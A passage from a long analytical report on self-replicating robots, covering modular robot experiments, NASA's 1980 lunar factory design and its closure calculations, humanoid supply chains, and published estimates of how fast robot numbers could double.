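For the MIT robot, the equivalent is robot + 8 modules → 2 robots. The Columbia experiment is less straightforward. Let K be a tetrahedron with its walking stick and T one without. On the slotted platform, the team showed

K + triangle + star → K + T

This alone does not meet the definition, because K produced a T, which lacks the stick that K used for lifting. But the team showed the other steps in the main experiment:

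- 3 links → triangle
- 3 links → star
- T + link → K

Adding all four lines gives K + 7 links → 2K, which does meet the definition. Physical robots have carried out each step, but in separate experiments. The demonstration on the platform ended with the new tetrahedron crawling away, before it had picked up a stick or helped build another tetrahedron.

| | Cornell | Columbia, on the platform | MIT |
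|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4 cubes | 7 links | 8 modules |
| New robot | 4 cubes | 6 links | 8 modules |
| Control | program in each cube | person at a keyboard | central computer |
| Supply | people refill two feeding points | triangle and star crawl into place | person hands over each module |
| Time | 2.5 minutes | about 10 minutes | over 40 minutes for soldering alone |

Each equation has the same number of modules on both sides because the robots rearrange modules but never make new ones. The total number of motors and processors therefore stays the same.

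The equations also leave out the powered table, the slotted platform and the operator. Whether these matter depends on whether we count them as machines in M₀ or as part of the surroundings. No step produces an operator, for example, so the Columbia robots can replicate themselves only if the operator is part of the surroundings.

### Simpler modules make copying harder

Weiss reported that Chirikjian criticised the Cornell experiment for combining complex starting materials in a trivial way. Chirikjian would have been more impressed by a robot that turned simple parts into something more complex. The criticism applies to all three projects. When a module has its own motor, processor and self-aligning joint, the parent has little to do except put it in roughly the right place. This makes copying easier, but the result shows less about whether robots could manufacture robots.

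Freitas and Merkle describe a plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for working towards simpler parts. Engineers start with a robot made of a few complex parts. Once it can copy itself, they double the number of parts and assembly steps, halve the complexity of each part and try again. Starting from four cubes, ten rounds would give 4,096 parts, each about a thousandth as complex as an original cube.

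Each round would also require engineers to halve the failure rate per step. A robot that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes four steps in a row without an error 96 per cent of the time. To match that over 4,096 steps without retries, it would have to fail only about once in 100,000 steps.

*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) shows that a system made of simpler parts needs much more machinery to copy itself. Its simulated system uses five types of block, including one that expands and one that glues its neighbours together. It needs six types of machine to sort the blocks, copy the instructions, read them and build from them. Unlike the Cornell tower, it copies its own instructions. But the simulation has no gravity or rotation, and the glued joints never break. The blocks also include ready-made actuators, so the system does not show how to make a motor.

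### A full cycle, but little useful work

The Cornell and MIT experiments start with one working robot and end with two of the same kind. None of the robots that learned to drive screws, load welding fixtures or service vacuum cleaners has copied itself. They do individual jobs, and people or other machines do the rest.

The modular robots, however, can't use ordinary tools or parts. The Cornell tower picks up only cubes made for it and does nothing but copy itself. Lipson told Owen it would be fairly easy to add modules with grippers or cameras. A tower with a gripper could do more, but it would be harder to copy, because the feeding points would have to supply different modules and the program would have to put each in the right place. The MIT robots come closer to useful work because they build load-bearing structures, but they too need purpose-made blocks.

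Using modules also moves much of the difficult assembly to an earlier stage. Each Truss Link has two screws in the connector at each end, so a seven-link robot contains at least 28 screws, and the robots drove none of them. A robot that had learned to use a screwdriver could help build the links, but it would still need a supply of motors, magnets and circuit boards.

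## What a robot factory would have to make for itself

The modular robots could copy themselves only because people gave them finished motors, magnets and circuit boards. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would need almost nothing from outside. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton seed, dig up soil and use it to expand itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. Nobody has built it, but the team's method for working out what such a factory must make also applies to a factory on Earth that makes humanoids.

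The team proposed to reach this goal in four phases. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, copies its program into the new arm and switches it on. The new arm then has to do the same. In Phase B the arm also assembles other products. In Phase C it receives only bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D only ores and soil. The Cornell and MIT robots did the assembly that Phase A requires, but neither copied its program into the new robot. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than A or B, because the machines that make the parts would also have to make their own parts.

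### A 100-ton seed

| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining robots | dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into slabs for the floor | 12 |
| Chemical sector | separate soil into elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication sector | cast and cut parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly sector | join, store and carry parts; repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Computer | control the factory | 2.2 |
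| Solar canopy | supply power | 22 |
| Radio beacons | guide the mobile robots | 1 |

Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring the soil to the factory's edge. The chemical sector would sort the mineral grains with electric fields and extract the elements with hydrofluoric acid. In the fabrication sector, a robot would make moulds, furnaces would cast parts in iron, aluminium and basalt, and lasers would cut them to size. Assembly robots would then join and check the parts. The factory would start as a disc 120 metres across and grow outwards under a roof of solar cells.

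The masses total between 63 and 146 tons. The team chose 100 tons partly because that was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. A much smaller seed would need a different design, because some equipment does not shrink well. The acid plant, for example, has a minimum mass of about a ton, and the seed contains two of 1.25 tons each.

Electronics are a weak point even in this table. It lists 3 tons of equipment for making them, but the lower total adds up only if those 3 tons are left out.

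The robots would spend the first working year unpacking the seed and paving the floor. After that, the factory would make 100 tons of its own machinery a year. If every seed's worth of machinery built one copy of itself each year, the factory would have 512 times as much machinery as the seed after ten working years. If all the machines worked together on each new unit, so that it could start work sooner, the factory would have about 12,400 times as much. In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. The team says output could reach a million tons a year in "10 years", which therefore means 20 calendar years.

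### Counting elements

The team calculated closure by comparing the chemical elements in the factory with those in lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) set out the method step by step. For each element n, they work out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical sector extracts, set at 0.93 for every element.

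The steel in a ball bearing is about 97 per cent iron, 1.5 per cent chromium and 1 per cent carbon. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains 13.2 per cent iron, 0.264 per cent chromium and only 0.0104 per cent carbon. Making one kilogram of bearing steel requires about 8 kilograms of soil for the iron, 6 for the chromium and 103 for the carbon. The same soil can supply all three, so the total is the 103 kilograms needed for the carbon.

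If the factory processes only R kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, it gets all it needs of each element whose soil requirement Rₙ is no larger than R, and a fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of each of the others. Closure is the fraction of the product's mass that it obtains this way. At 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, closure for bearing steel is about 99 per cent. But the missing 1 per cent is nearly all carbon, and without it the iron is too soft for a bearing.

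For the whole factory, the answer depends on how many elements it contains:

| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kilogram for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler list of US materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

With the 18-element design, the factory would have to process 4,500 tons of soil to make 100 tons of machinery. But in all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product is enough for more than 90 per cent closure. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might be cheaper. They don't list the imports for this seed, but they name microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely candidates for space factories generally. Freitas and Gilbreath also quote closures of 90 to 96 per cent, but those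 come from earlier studies of space factories that would not reproduce.

The assumption that the factory can extract 93 per cent of every element is generous, especially for carbon, which makes up one part in ten thousand of lunar soil. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts elements, not parts. Lunar soil is 20 per cent silicon, so the silicon in a computer chip counts as fully supplied even if the factory can't make chips. The 100 per cent figure means that the soil contains enough of every element the factory needs, not that the factory could make all of its own parts.

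### Every machine brings its own parts

The team proposed a procedure called closure engineering to find out whether a factory could make everything it needs. Engineers list every part of the factory and check whether some machine in it can make each one. If none can, they add a machine that can, list that machine's parts and check again. In each round, they ask whether the factory can make each part, make enough of them and make them fast enough. They ask the same questions about materials, energy and control. In a related NASA design, for example, each factory would make the solar panels that its copies need.

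The procedure may never end. Suppose the original factory has N kinds of parts, and making each kind requires, on average, machines with m further kinds of parts that are not yet on the list. Those need m² more per original part, and so on, so the total is

N(1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

if m is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds of parts to begin with, the list grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5, and to 100,000 if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list has no end.

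In practice m falls as the list grows, because a lathe that makes shafts for one machine can make them for the next. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s system at Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts with six computer-controlled machine tools. The NASA team also relied on the argument that existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and that making them takes fewer kinds of machines than there are kinds of parts. Full closure is therefore possible in principle, but a finite list can still be as long as the inventory of the world economy. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

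Ball bearings show how the list grows. A bearing has two hardened steel rings, a set of balls and a cage to keep the balls apart. A lathe cuts the rings, a furnace hardens them, and a grinder gives them their final shape. The grinder in turn contains:

- a heavy cast-iron bed, which requires a foundry
- a grinding wheel, usually made of aluminium oxide grains that come from an electric furnace
- a diamond tool for reshaping the worn wheel, and synthetic diamond requires a high-pressure press
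- motors, which require copper wire and often magnets
- a controller, which requires chips
- bearings for its own spindle

Because the grinders that make bearings also contain bearings, the seed must include some to start with. A grinder that makes a million bearings and wears out ten leaves more than enough for its successors. Accuracy also need not decline from one generation to the next. Rolling balls between grooved plates with a fine abrasive wears down the balls' high spots and can make them rounder than the plates. Machine builders in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used similar methods to make precise tools with cruder ones.

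The controller is much harder to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product, several tons compared with several ounces. A chip plant contains hundreds of machines, and the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, weigh well over 100 tons each, more than the entire lunar seed. A motor controller can use much simpler chips, which older and smaller equipment can make, but making them still requires very pure silicon, clean rooms and dozens of process chemicals.

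A figure of 95 per cent closure by mass can be misleading. A factory that makes 60-kilogram robots at that level imports 3 kilograms of parts for each one. Those parts could include every chip, camera and position sensor in the robot, and if the factory can't make them, it can't finish any robots without imports.

One part of information closure, storing the design, has become easier. The NASA team estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. But robots would also need to know how to handle problems the design doesn't cover, such as a bearing ring that comes out of the furnace slightly warped. People currently handle many of these problems.

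### A parts ledger for a humanoid

The same procedure works for a humanoid. The cost shares below come from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026), which estimates that the parts for one robot cost about $30,000 to $150,000. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* (2026) gives each country's share of production capacity, and Humanoid.guide (2026) gives market shares for reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The columns on machines and automation mostly describe common factory practice.

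| Parts | Share of cost | Machines needed | How automated | Where supply is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 5–10% | mills, casting and moulding machines | highly, in large batches | many suppliers |
| Motors and magnets | part of the 40–60% for actuators | presses, coil winders; for magnets, refineries and furnaces | motors highly | magnets: China 90% |
| Reducers | part of actuators | gear cutters, grinders, measuring machines | partly; slow to expand | Nabtesco 65% and Harmonic Drive 50% of their respective types |
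| Screws and bearings | part of actuators | lathes, furnaces, grinders | bearings highly; roller screws less | bearings: China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20%; few makers of roller screws |
| Batteries | 5–10% | coating, winding and filling lines | highly | a few large Asian firms |
| Sensors | 10–20% | chip and lens plants; calibration rigs | cameras highly; force sensors little | few makers of force sensors |
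| Hands | mostly within actuators and sensors | small versions of the machines for joints | varies with design | no standard design |
| Wiring | part of the remaining 10–15% | wire-drawing and crimping machines | cutting highly; routing little | many suppliers |
| Processors and control | 10–15% | chip plants, board assembly lines | very highly | NVIDIA for many main computers |

Few makers publish the mass of each part, but a breakdown by mass would be very different from one by cost. If a 60-kilogram robot contained 300 grams of chips, they would make up 0.5 per cent of its mass, although processors and control account for 10 to 15 per cent of its cost. The structure would make up a much larger share of the mass than of the cost. Cost is the better guide to closure here because it reflects some of the work and equipment needed to make a part, but it also includes suppliers' profits and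 depends on how many parts they make.

Actuators, which move the joints, are the largest item. A rotary actuator usually combines a motor, a reducer, bearings, a position sensor and a driver board, which controls the current. Some legs and arms use linear actuators, in which a roller screw turns rotation into a straight push. McKinsey reports that Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. A factory that made 10,000 such robots a year in 2,000 working hours would need a body actuator about every 26 seconds and a hand actuator about every 14 seconds.

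Those rates are well suited to fixed automation. In car plants, machines already stamp the thin steel sheets for motors, insert the copper windings and fit the magnets. An automated joint line would then press in the bearings, add the reducer and electronics, and measure how smoothly the joint turns. Such lines can save a great deal of human labour, but the joint line, like the final assembly lines at Liuzhou, only assembles finished parts, including the reducer, the bearings and the driver board. Humanoid.guide estimates that China does 55 per cent of this module assembly, but a company with an automated joint line, there or elsewhere, may still have to buy the parts that are hardest to make.

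Hands and wiring would take longer to automate. A hand packs many small motors and cables into a tight space, and its design may change with each new model. Wiring harnesses are made of cheap parts, but workers usually have to bend and route the wires by hand. Force sensors also need careful calibration with known loads in several directions. McKinsey notes that sensor makers have little automation and can borrow less from car or phone production than motor makers can.

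### Magnets, reducers and chips

The three hardest dependencies have different causes, and for magnets the cause is the materials. Strong, compact motors use neodymium magnets, which engineers invented a few years after the NASA study. According to McKinsey, China does about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining but has around 90 per cent of the capacity for refining the metals and making magnets. A new mine elsewhere would therefore not be enough, because the supplier also has to separate neodymium from chemically similar elements, make an alloy, grind it to powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it, and magnetise the result. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus.

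This would be much worse on the Moon. About 30 per cent of a neodymium magnet is neodymium, and lunar soil contains only 38 parts per million, so by the NASA formula one kilogram of magnets would take about 8.4 tons of soil. A designer could use electromagnets instead, as some industrial motors do, but the motor would be heavier for the same turning force, and the robot would need more structure and battery to carry it. This substitution would shorten the list of materials but make the robot worse, as does cutting the number of elements from 84 to 18.

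Reducers are made from ordinary materials but require unusual precision. In a common type, the strain-wave or harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and pushes the cup's teeth into a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, one full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor. The plug also bends the cup twice per turn. At 3,000 turns a minute, the cup bends 100 times a second, or nearly 3 million times in eight hours. Small errors in the teeth make the joint loose or rough, and a flaw in the steel can become a crack.

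McKinsey expects strain-wave drives to be a bottleneck because suppliers need special tooling, precise measuring equipment and lengthy testing before they can add capacity. Humanoid.guide estimates that Chinese makers have reached 42 per cent of the market, with prices 30 to 70 per cent lower. Production may therefore not stay concentrated in Japan, but a factory in any country would still need the grinders and measuring machines.

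Current shortages are a poor guide to what would be hardest for a robot factory to make for itself. McKinsey rates roller screws as an acute supply risk but finds no shortage of chips for humanoids. The difficulty with computing is combining processors, joint controllers and safety systems that different firms designed for other purposes. Robot makers can buy chips easily because large chip plants already exist. A factory that had to make everything itself could make roller screws with good lathes, furnaces and grinders, which it would need for bearings anyway, but making chips would require an entire additional industry.

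### Designs that shorten the list

RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, avoids most of these problems by relying on outside suppliers for the difficult parts. It melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers, and it can print many of the brackets and other plastic pieces for another printer. The owner buys the motors, metal rods, heated nozzle, electronics and plastic thread, and assembles the printer. In NASA's terms, RepRap makes some of its own parts but does none of the assembly in Phase A. It spread anyway, because hobbyists could buy the missing parts cheaply and enjoyed the work. Counting parts can overstate how much of itself a machine like RepRap makes, since dozens of plastic brackets may weigh less than a few motors and rods.

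The Autofac, which exists only as a proposal, would do much more of the work. It would be a 50-kilogram metal shed, one metre on each side, containing robot arms and small machine tools. It would take in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and turn it into a second shed and a can of scrap. An AI system in a remote data centre would control the arms and ask people for help when it got stuck. About 92 per cent of the material would be steel and 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid. The last 2 per cent, about a kilogram, would include the electronics, copper wire, insulation and grinding wheels.

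The designer estimates that the Autofac would copy itself in five weeks, based on the year or so a machinist would need to build the machines in an ordinary workshop. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the size, so at the same speed they would finish a cut in a fifth of the time. It would work four times as many hours as a person but take twice as long over each task. One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

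The factor of five is the weakest part of the estimate, because checking a part or working out why a cutter broke is no quicker in a small shed. If such work took up half of the machinist's year, copying would take about 16 weeks instead of five. The designer's proportions of steel and other materials also come from the US economy as a whole, so they are a rough guess for a box of machine tools.

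To keep the list short, the Autofac would use steel in place of many plastics, and hardened steel cutters in place of carbide ones. The steel cutters would wear out faster, but the Autofac could resharpen them itself. Existing factories use plastic and carbide because they are usually cheaper, so the Autofac might be able to copy itself and still lose money on everything it sold. It also wouldn't make its own steel. A very small steel furnace loses too much heat, and the designer guesses that the smallest sensible one could supply 15,000 Autofacs. Materials closure would therefore require a large colony of Autofacs.

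Plans for space make similar compromises. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, proposes sending four robots to an asteroid with several thousand circuit boards. The robots would use nineteenth-century methods and local material to make their own frames, legs and covers, as well as simple mechanical helpers that need no electronics. In his simulation, they grow to 3,000 robots and build the frame of a space station in about 12 years. Because the robots depend on the chips they bring, the number of boards sets a firm limit on the number of robots. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* suggests that a printer for plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could serve as a universal constructor. It would replace many machines with one, but would still have to make or import its own precision and electronic parts.

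### Does one factory have to do everything?

A company that makes humanoids on Earth can reasonably argue that its robots could work in existing factories, which together are already close to full closure. It would then not need a 100-ton seed or a cleverly designed shed, or have to redesign its robots around 18 elements or steel cutters.

Phone-parts suppliers are already moving into humanoid robots. The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* (2026) reports that Lingyi iTech, which makes precision parts for phones, plans a factory in Beijing for 10,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. Two other phone suppliers, Lens Technology and AAC Technologies, made parts for a robot that ran the Beijing half-marathon. Batteries, cameras and small metal parts carry over well from phones to humanoids, but phones don't contain roller screws or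 strain-wave drives, so the article overstates the overlap when it calls the components the same.

Industry can certainly make every part of a humanoid, but the answer to NASA's other two questions is still no, because it can't yet make enough of some parts, or make them fast enough, for very large numbers of robots. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until robot makers promise large orders, and robot makers can't promise them while parts are so expensive. Robots that do useful work would help to break this standoff by creating demand.

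The world economy has this closure only as a whole, since no single company or country makes everything it needs. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries, and reported that nearly every robot developer depended on critical parts from China and elsewhere in Asia. An American factory staffed entirely by robots could still stop if China withheld export licences for magnets. It would be in much the same position as a lunar factory waiting for a shipment from Earth, though it would be more likely to find another supplier.

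Robots would also have to replace the workers who calibrate force sensors, route cables and set up gear grinders. The tests in kitchens and car plants show only a small part of the skills this work would require.

Even with those skills, robots would have to wait for more machines. As an invented example, suppose each humanoid needs 20 reducers and one grinder can finish the gears for 20,000 reducers a year. A factory making 10,000 robots a year would need ten grinders, which it could probably buy. Making ten million robots a year would take 10,000 grinders. Before the robots could tend them, someone would have to cast the beds, grind the spindles and make the controllers.

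## How fast robots could multiply

If robots could do all the work of making robots, down to casting the beds of the grinders, each new robot would help make the next ones, and their number could grow like money at compound interest. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that such robots could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. But the arithmetic is simple enough to check, and others have since criticised it or made more detailed estimates.

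### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth to start after AI has taken over cognitive work such as planning, design and management. They think physical work will come later because it is more varied, there is less recorded data to learn from, and robots face real-world complications that software avoids. They also expect physical growth to be slower than progress in AI, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

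In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system watches what they do, advises each of them and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken the office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. This gain can happen only once, because there is a limit to how well people can work.

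In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large collection of machines in many factories to copy itself, as Gitik's definition allows, rather than any single robot doing so alone. Many of the first machines might be humanoids.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines copy themselves much faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They originally called this an upper bound on the speed, but one of them agreed that "upper bound" was wrong after a reader commented on the forum version that evolution need not have found the fastest design. The analogy could also make the estimate too fast,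 because fruit flies don't have to build tools such as lathes. The estimate of one doubling a year belongs to the second stage and doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

### Where "about once a year" comes from

The estimate assumes that physical technology stays fixed and that AI can control a robot's body as well as people control their own. One author specified in the forum comments that the AI would be as capable as top human experts, but no more so. The robots that fail at one screw in three are far below that level.

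Davidson and Hadshar use two methods. The first divides the value of a factory's equipment by the value of what it produces in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (their note misprints trillions as billions). If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about 2.1 years. Construction time and labour costs would slow this down, but automated factories could also run day and night, and they think this would more than offset the labour costs. They then guess that AI management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

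The second method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

This is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar explain. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner might spread that cost over ten years. If robots doubled every year, each year's output would have to pay for a complete new set of factories, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Building the factories quickly would add to the cost. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. If half of a robot's cost currently pays for human cognitive work that AI could do almost free, the doubling time falls back to about a year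 or less.

How quickly a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its productivity. The middle of UBTECH's range for the Walker S2 is 40 per cent of a person's productivity. At that level, a robot working three times a person's hours would earn $48,000 a year and pay for itself in 25 months, before any of the corrections.

The note also gives two different conclusions about the doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over ten years, robots that double every year multiply by about 1,000, while robots that double every three years multiply by about ten.

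For comparison, Davidson and Hadshar report that the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year. That figure doesn't measure how fast robots can reproduce, because people did most of the work of building them and manufacturers built only as many as customers ordered.

### A simple growth rate

Suppose each robot works h hours a year and spends a fraction u of that time on upkeep. It has h(1 − u) hours left for building. If a copy takes C robot-hours across the whole supply chain, each robot makes h(1 − u)/C copies a year. If robots last L years on average, a share 1/L of them wears out each year. The growth rate is therefore

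g = h(1 − u)/C − 1/L

and the stock doubles every ln 2/g years, or about 0.69/g.

A robot that works 6,000 hours a year and spends 10 per cent of them on upkeep has 5,400 hours left for building copies. If each copy takes 5,000 robot-hours and robots last five years, the stock grows at a rate of 5,400/5,000 − 1/5 = 0.88 a year and doubles in about 0.8 years. If a copy takes 30,000 hours, the rate is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, and the stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year even though the robots spend all their time making and maintaining robots. The break-even point is 27,000 hours per copy, the amount of building work one robot does in its lifetime.

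These inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes unlimited supplies of everything else, including energy, materials and chips. The 5,000 hours must also cover each copy's share of building new mines, power stations and factories, because the existing ones are already in use.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.88 | 0.8 years |
| Robots last two years instead of five | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
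| Half of the building hours go to other work | 0.34 | 2 years |
| Robots work at a quarter of the speed | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Four fifths of the building hours go to other work | 0.016 | 43 years |

The last row corresponds to today's economy. *The Industrial Explosion* bases its estimate on robots reinvesting everything they produce. One author acknowledged this in the comments, noting that people today consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent, and expected doublings to take five times as long at that rate. The formula gives a much longer delay, because most new robots would only replace worn-out ones.

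### The 2026 estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the most detailed estimate so far in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, though he writes that current systems are not close to this. He then applies a method von Neumann devised to US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to find the fastest rate at which an economy with AGI could grow.

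Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details. If people consume nothing and there is no trade, all output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of equipment, uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 40 cents can buy new equipment, which allows the economy to grow by 40 per cent a year.

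The real tables give these doubling times, in years, with each row adding another obstacle:

| | Factories at today's hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus some consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

This improves on Davidson and Hadshar's first method, which counted the equipment in manufacturing but not in mines or power stations. The central case assumes a $30,000 robot. Binder claims that robots and chips costing ten times as much would not affect growth significantly. But in his own series, with factories running day and night, they would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years.

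In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months if factories also change their methods. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older techniques that use more labour and less equipment. He acknowledges several of these gains are uncertain.

The speed of growth also depends on the starting point. The economy makes many consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools for building more robots are scarce. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

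These results are not independent of the 2025 estimate. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise economic growth, even without automated research. But all of this work assumes that AI can automate production. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

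### Energy, mines and chip plants

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories can't multiply faster than solar panels can collect the energy to make more panels. If a panel takes energy E to make and delivers energy P a year, its energy payback time is T = E/P years. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, the number of panels grows at a rate of 1/T a year.

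Binder addresses this problem in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Counting the whole supply chain, he finds that today's utility-scale solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to replace itself. Even if all its power went into building more solar, growth would be limited to 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 1.1 years. An all-electric economy running on solar power could double every 1.4 years. The objection is sound, but on these figures it slows growth by months rather than stopping it.

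Binder also sketches a solar grid that would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, mainly because it would use very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. With factories and delays included, the grid could double in two weeks to a month. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody has deployed at scale, and Binder expects that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might then limit growth.

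Mines and factories also take years to build. If a mine takes three years, robots could still double more often than that, because builders can start many mines at once. If robots double every year, they will need eight times as many mines in three years, so builders have to start seven new mines for each existing one. But the machines and labour for this must come from an economy one eighth the size of the one that will use the mines.

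Binder models this delay with an extra factor, which also works in the simple growth formula:

g = [h(1 − u)/C] × e^(−gτ) − 1/L

where τ is the delay between doing the work and getting a working robot. The factor e^(−gτ) is the size of the stock when the robots did the work, as a share of its size when the copies start working. With the starting values used above, the doubling times are:

| Delay | 5,000 robot-hours per copy | 2,500 robot-hours per copy |
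|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 15 months |

With a two-year delay, the number of robots can still double every two years, but better robots help less. Halving the work per copy cuts the doubling time by more than half without a delay, but only by about a third with a two-year delay.

Chip plants may be the hardest case. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant writes that an advanced plant takes two to four years to build. Staff then need another year or two to raise the share of chips that work, because each batch of silicon wafers can take months to pass through thousands of steps. The engineer expects AGI and capable humanoids to help advanced chip capacity grow faster, and guesses that growth would rise from 14 per cent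 a year to about 17 or 18 per cent over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five. Humanoids would help little, because these plants already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

Binder argued in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chip plants are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by expanding the sector more. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his tables. He and the engineer are partly answering different questions, since Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of factories, while the engineer describes the next few years, when the mix would still be wrong.

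### Missing parts and remaining workers

If robots need a part they can't make, the supply of that part limits how many robots there can be. Suppose outside suppliers make enough of it for F robots a year and each robot lasts L years. The number of robots then levels off at F × L, however fast they work.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world's suppliers of reducers could equip about 500,000 humanoids a year if they had no other customers. At that rate, if each robot lasted five years, the stock would stop growing at 2.5 million. But Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged. Reducers would therefore slow growth only for a while. But a part whose supply grows by 18 per cent a year would eventually limit growth in robot production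 to the same rate, unless designers found a way to use less of it.

Jobs that only people can do would limit growth in a similar way. Binder replies that workers who lose their other jobs could move to these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a little over four doublings, and he thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. His reply is reasonable for simple tasks, but someone who has lost an office job can't calibrate force sensors or set up a gear grinder a month later. The last remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate.

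A more basic doubt is whether today's robot bodies are good enough. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker argues that the humanoids now on sale handle objects far less well than people do. Binder counters that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, and that people have used remote-controlled arms for surgery and handling radioactive material. So machines can already do skilled physical work if the controller is good enough.

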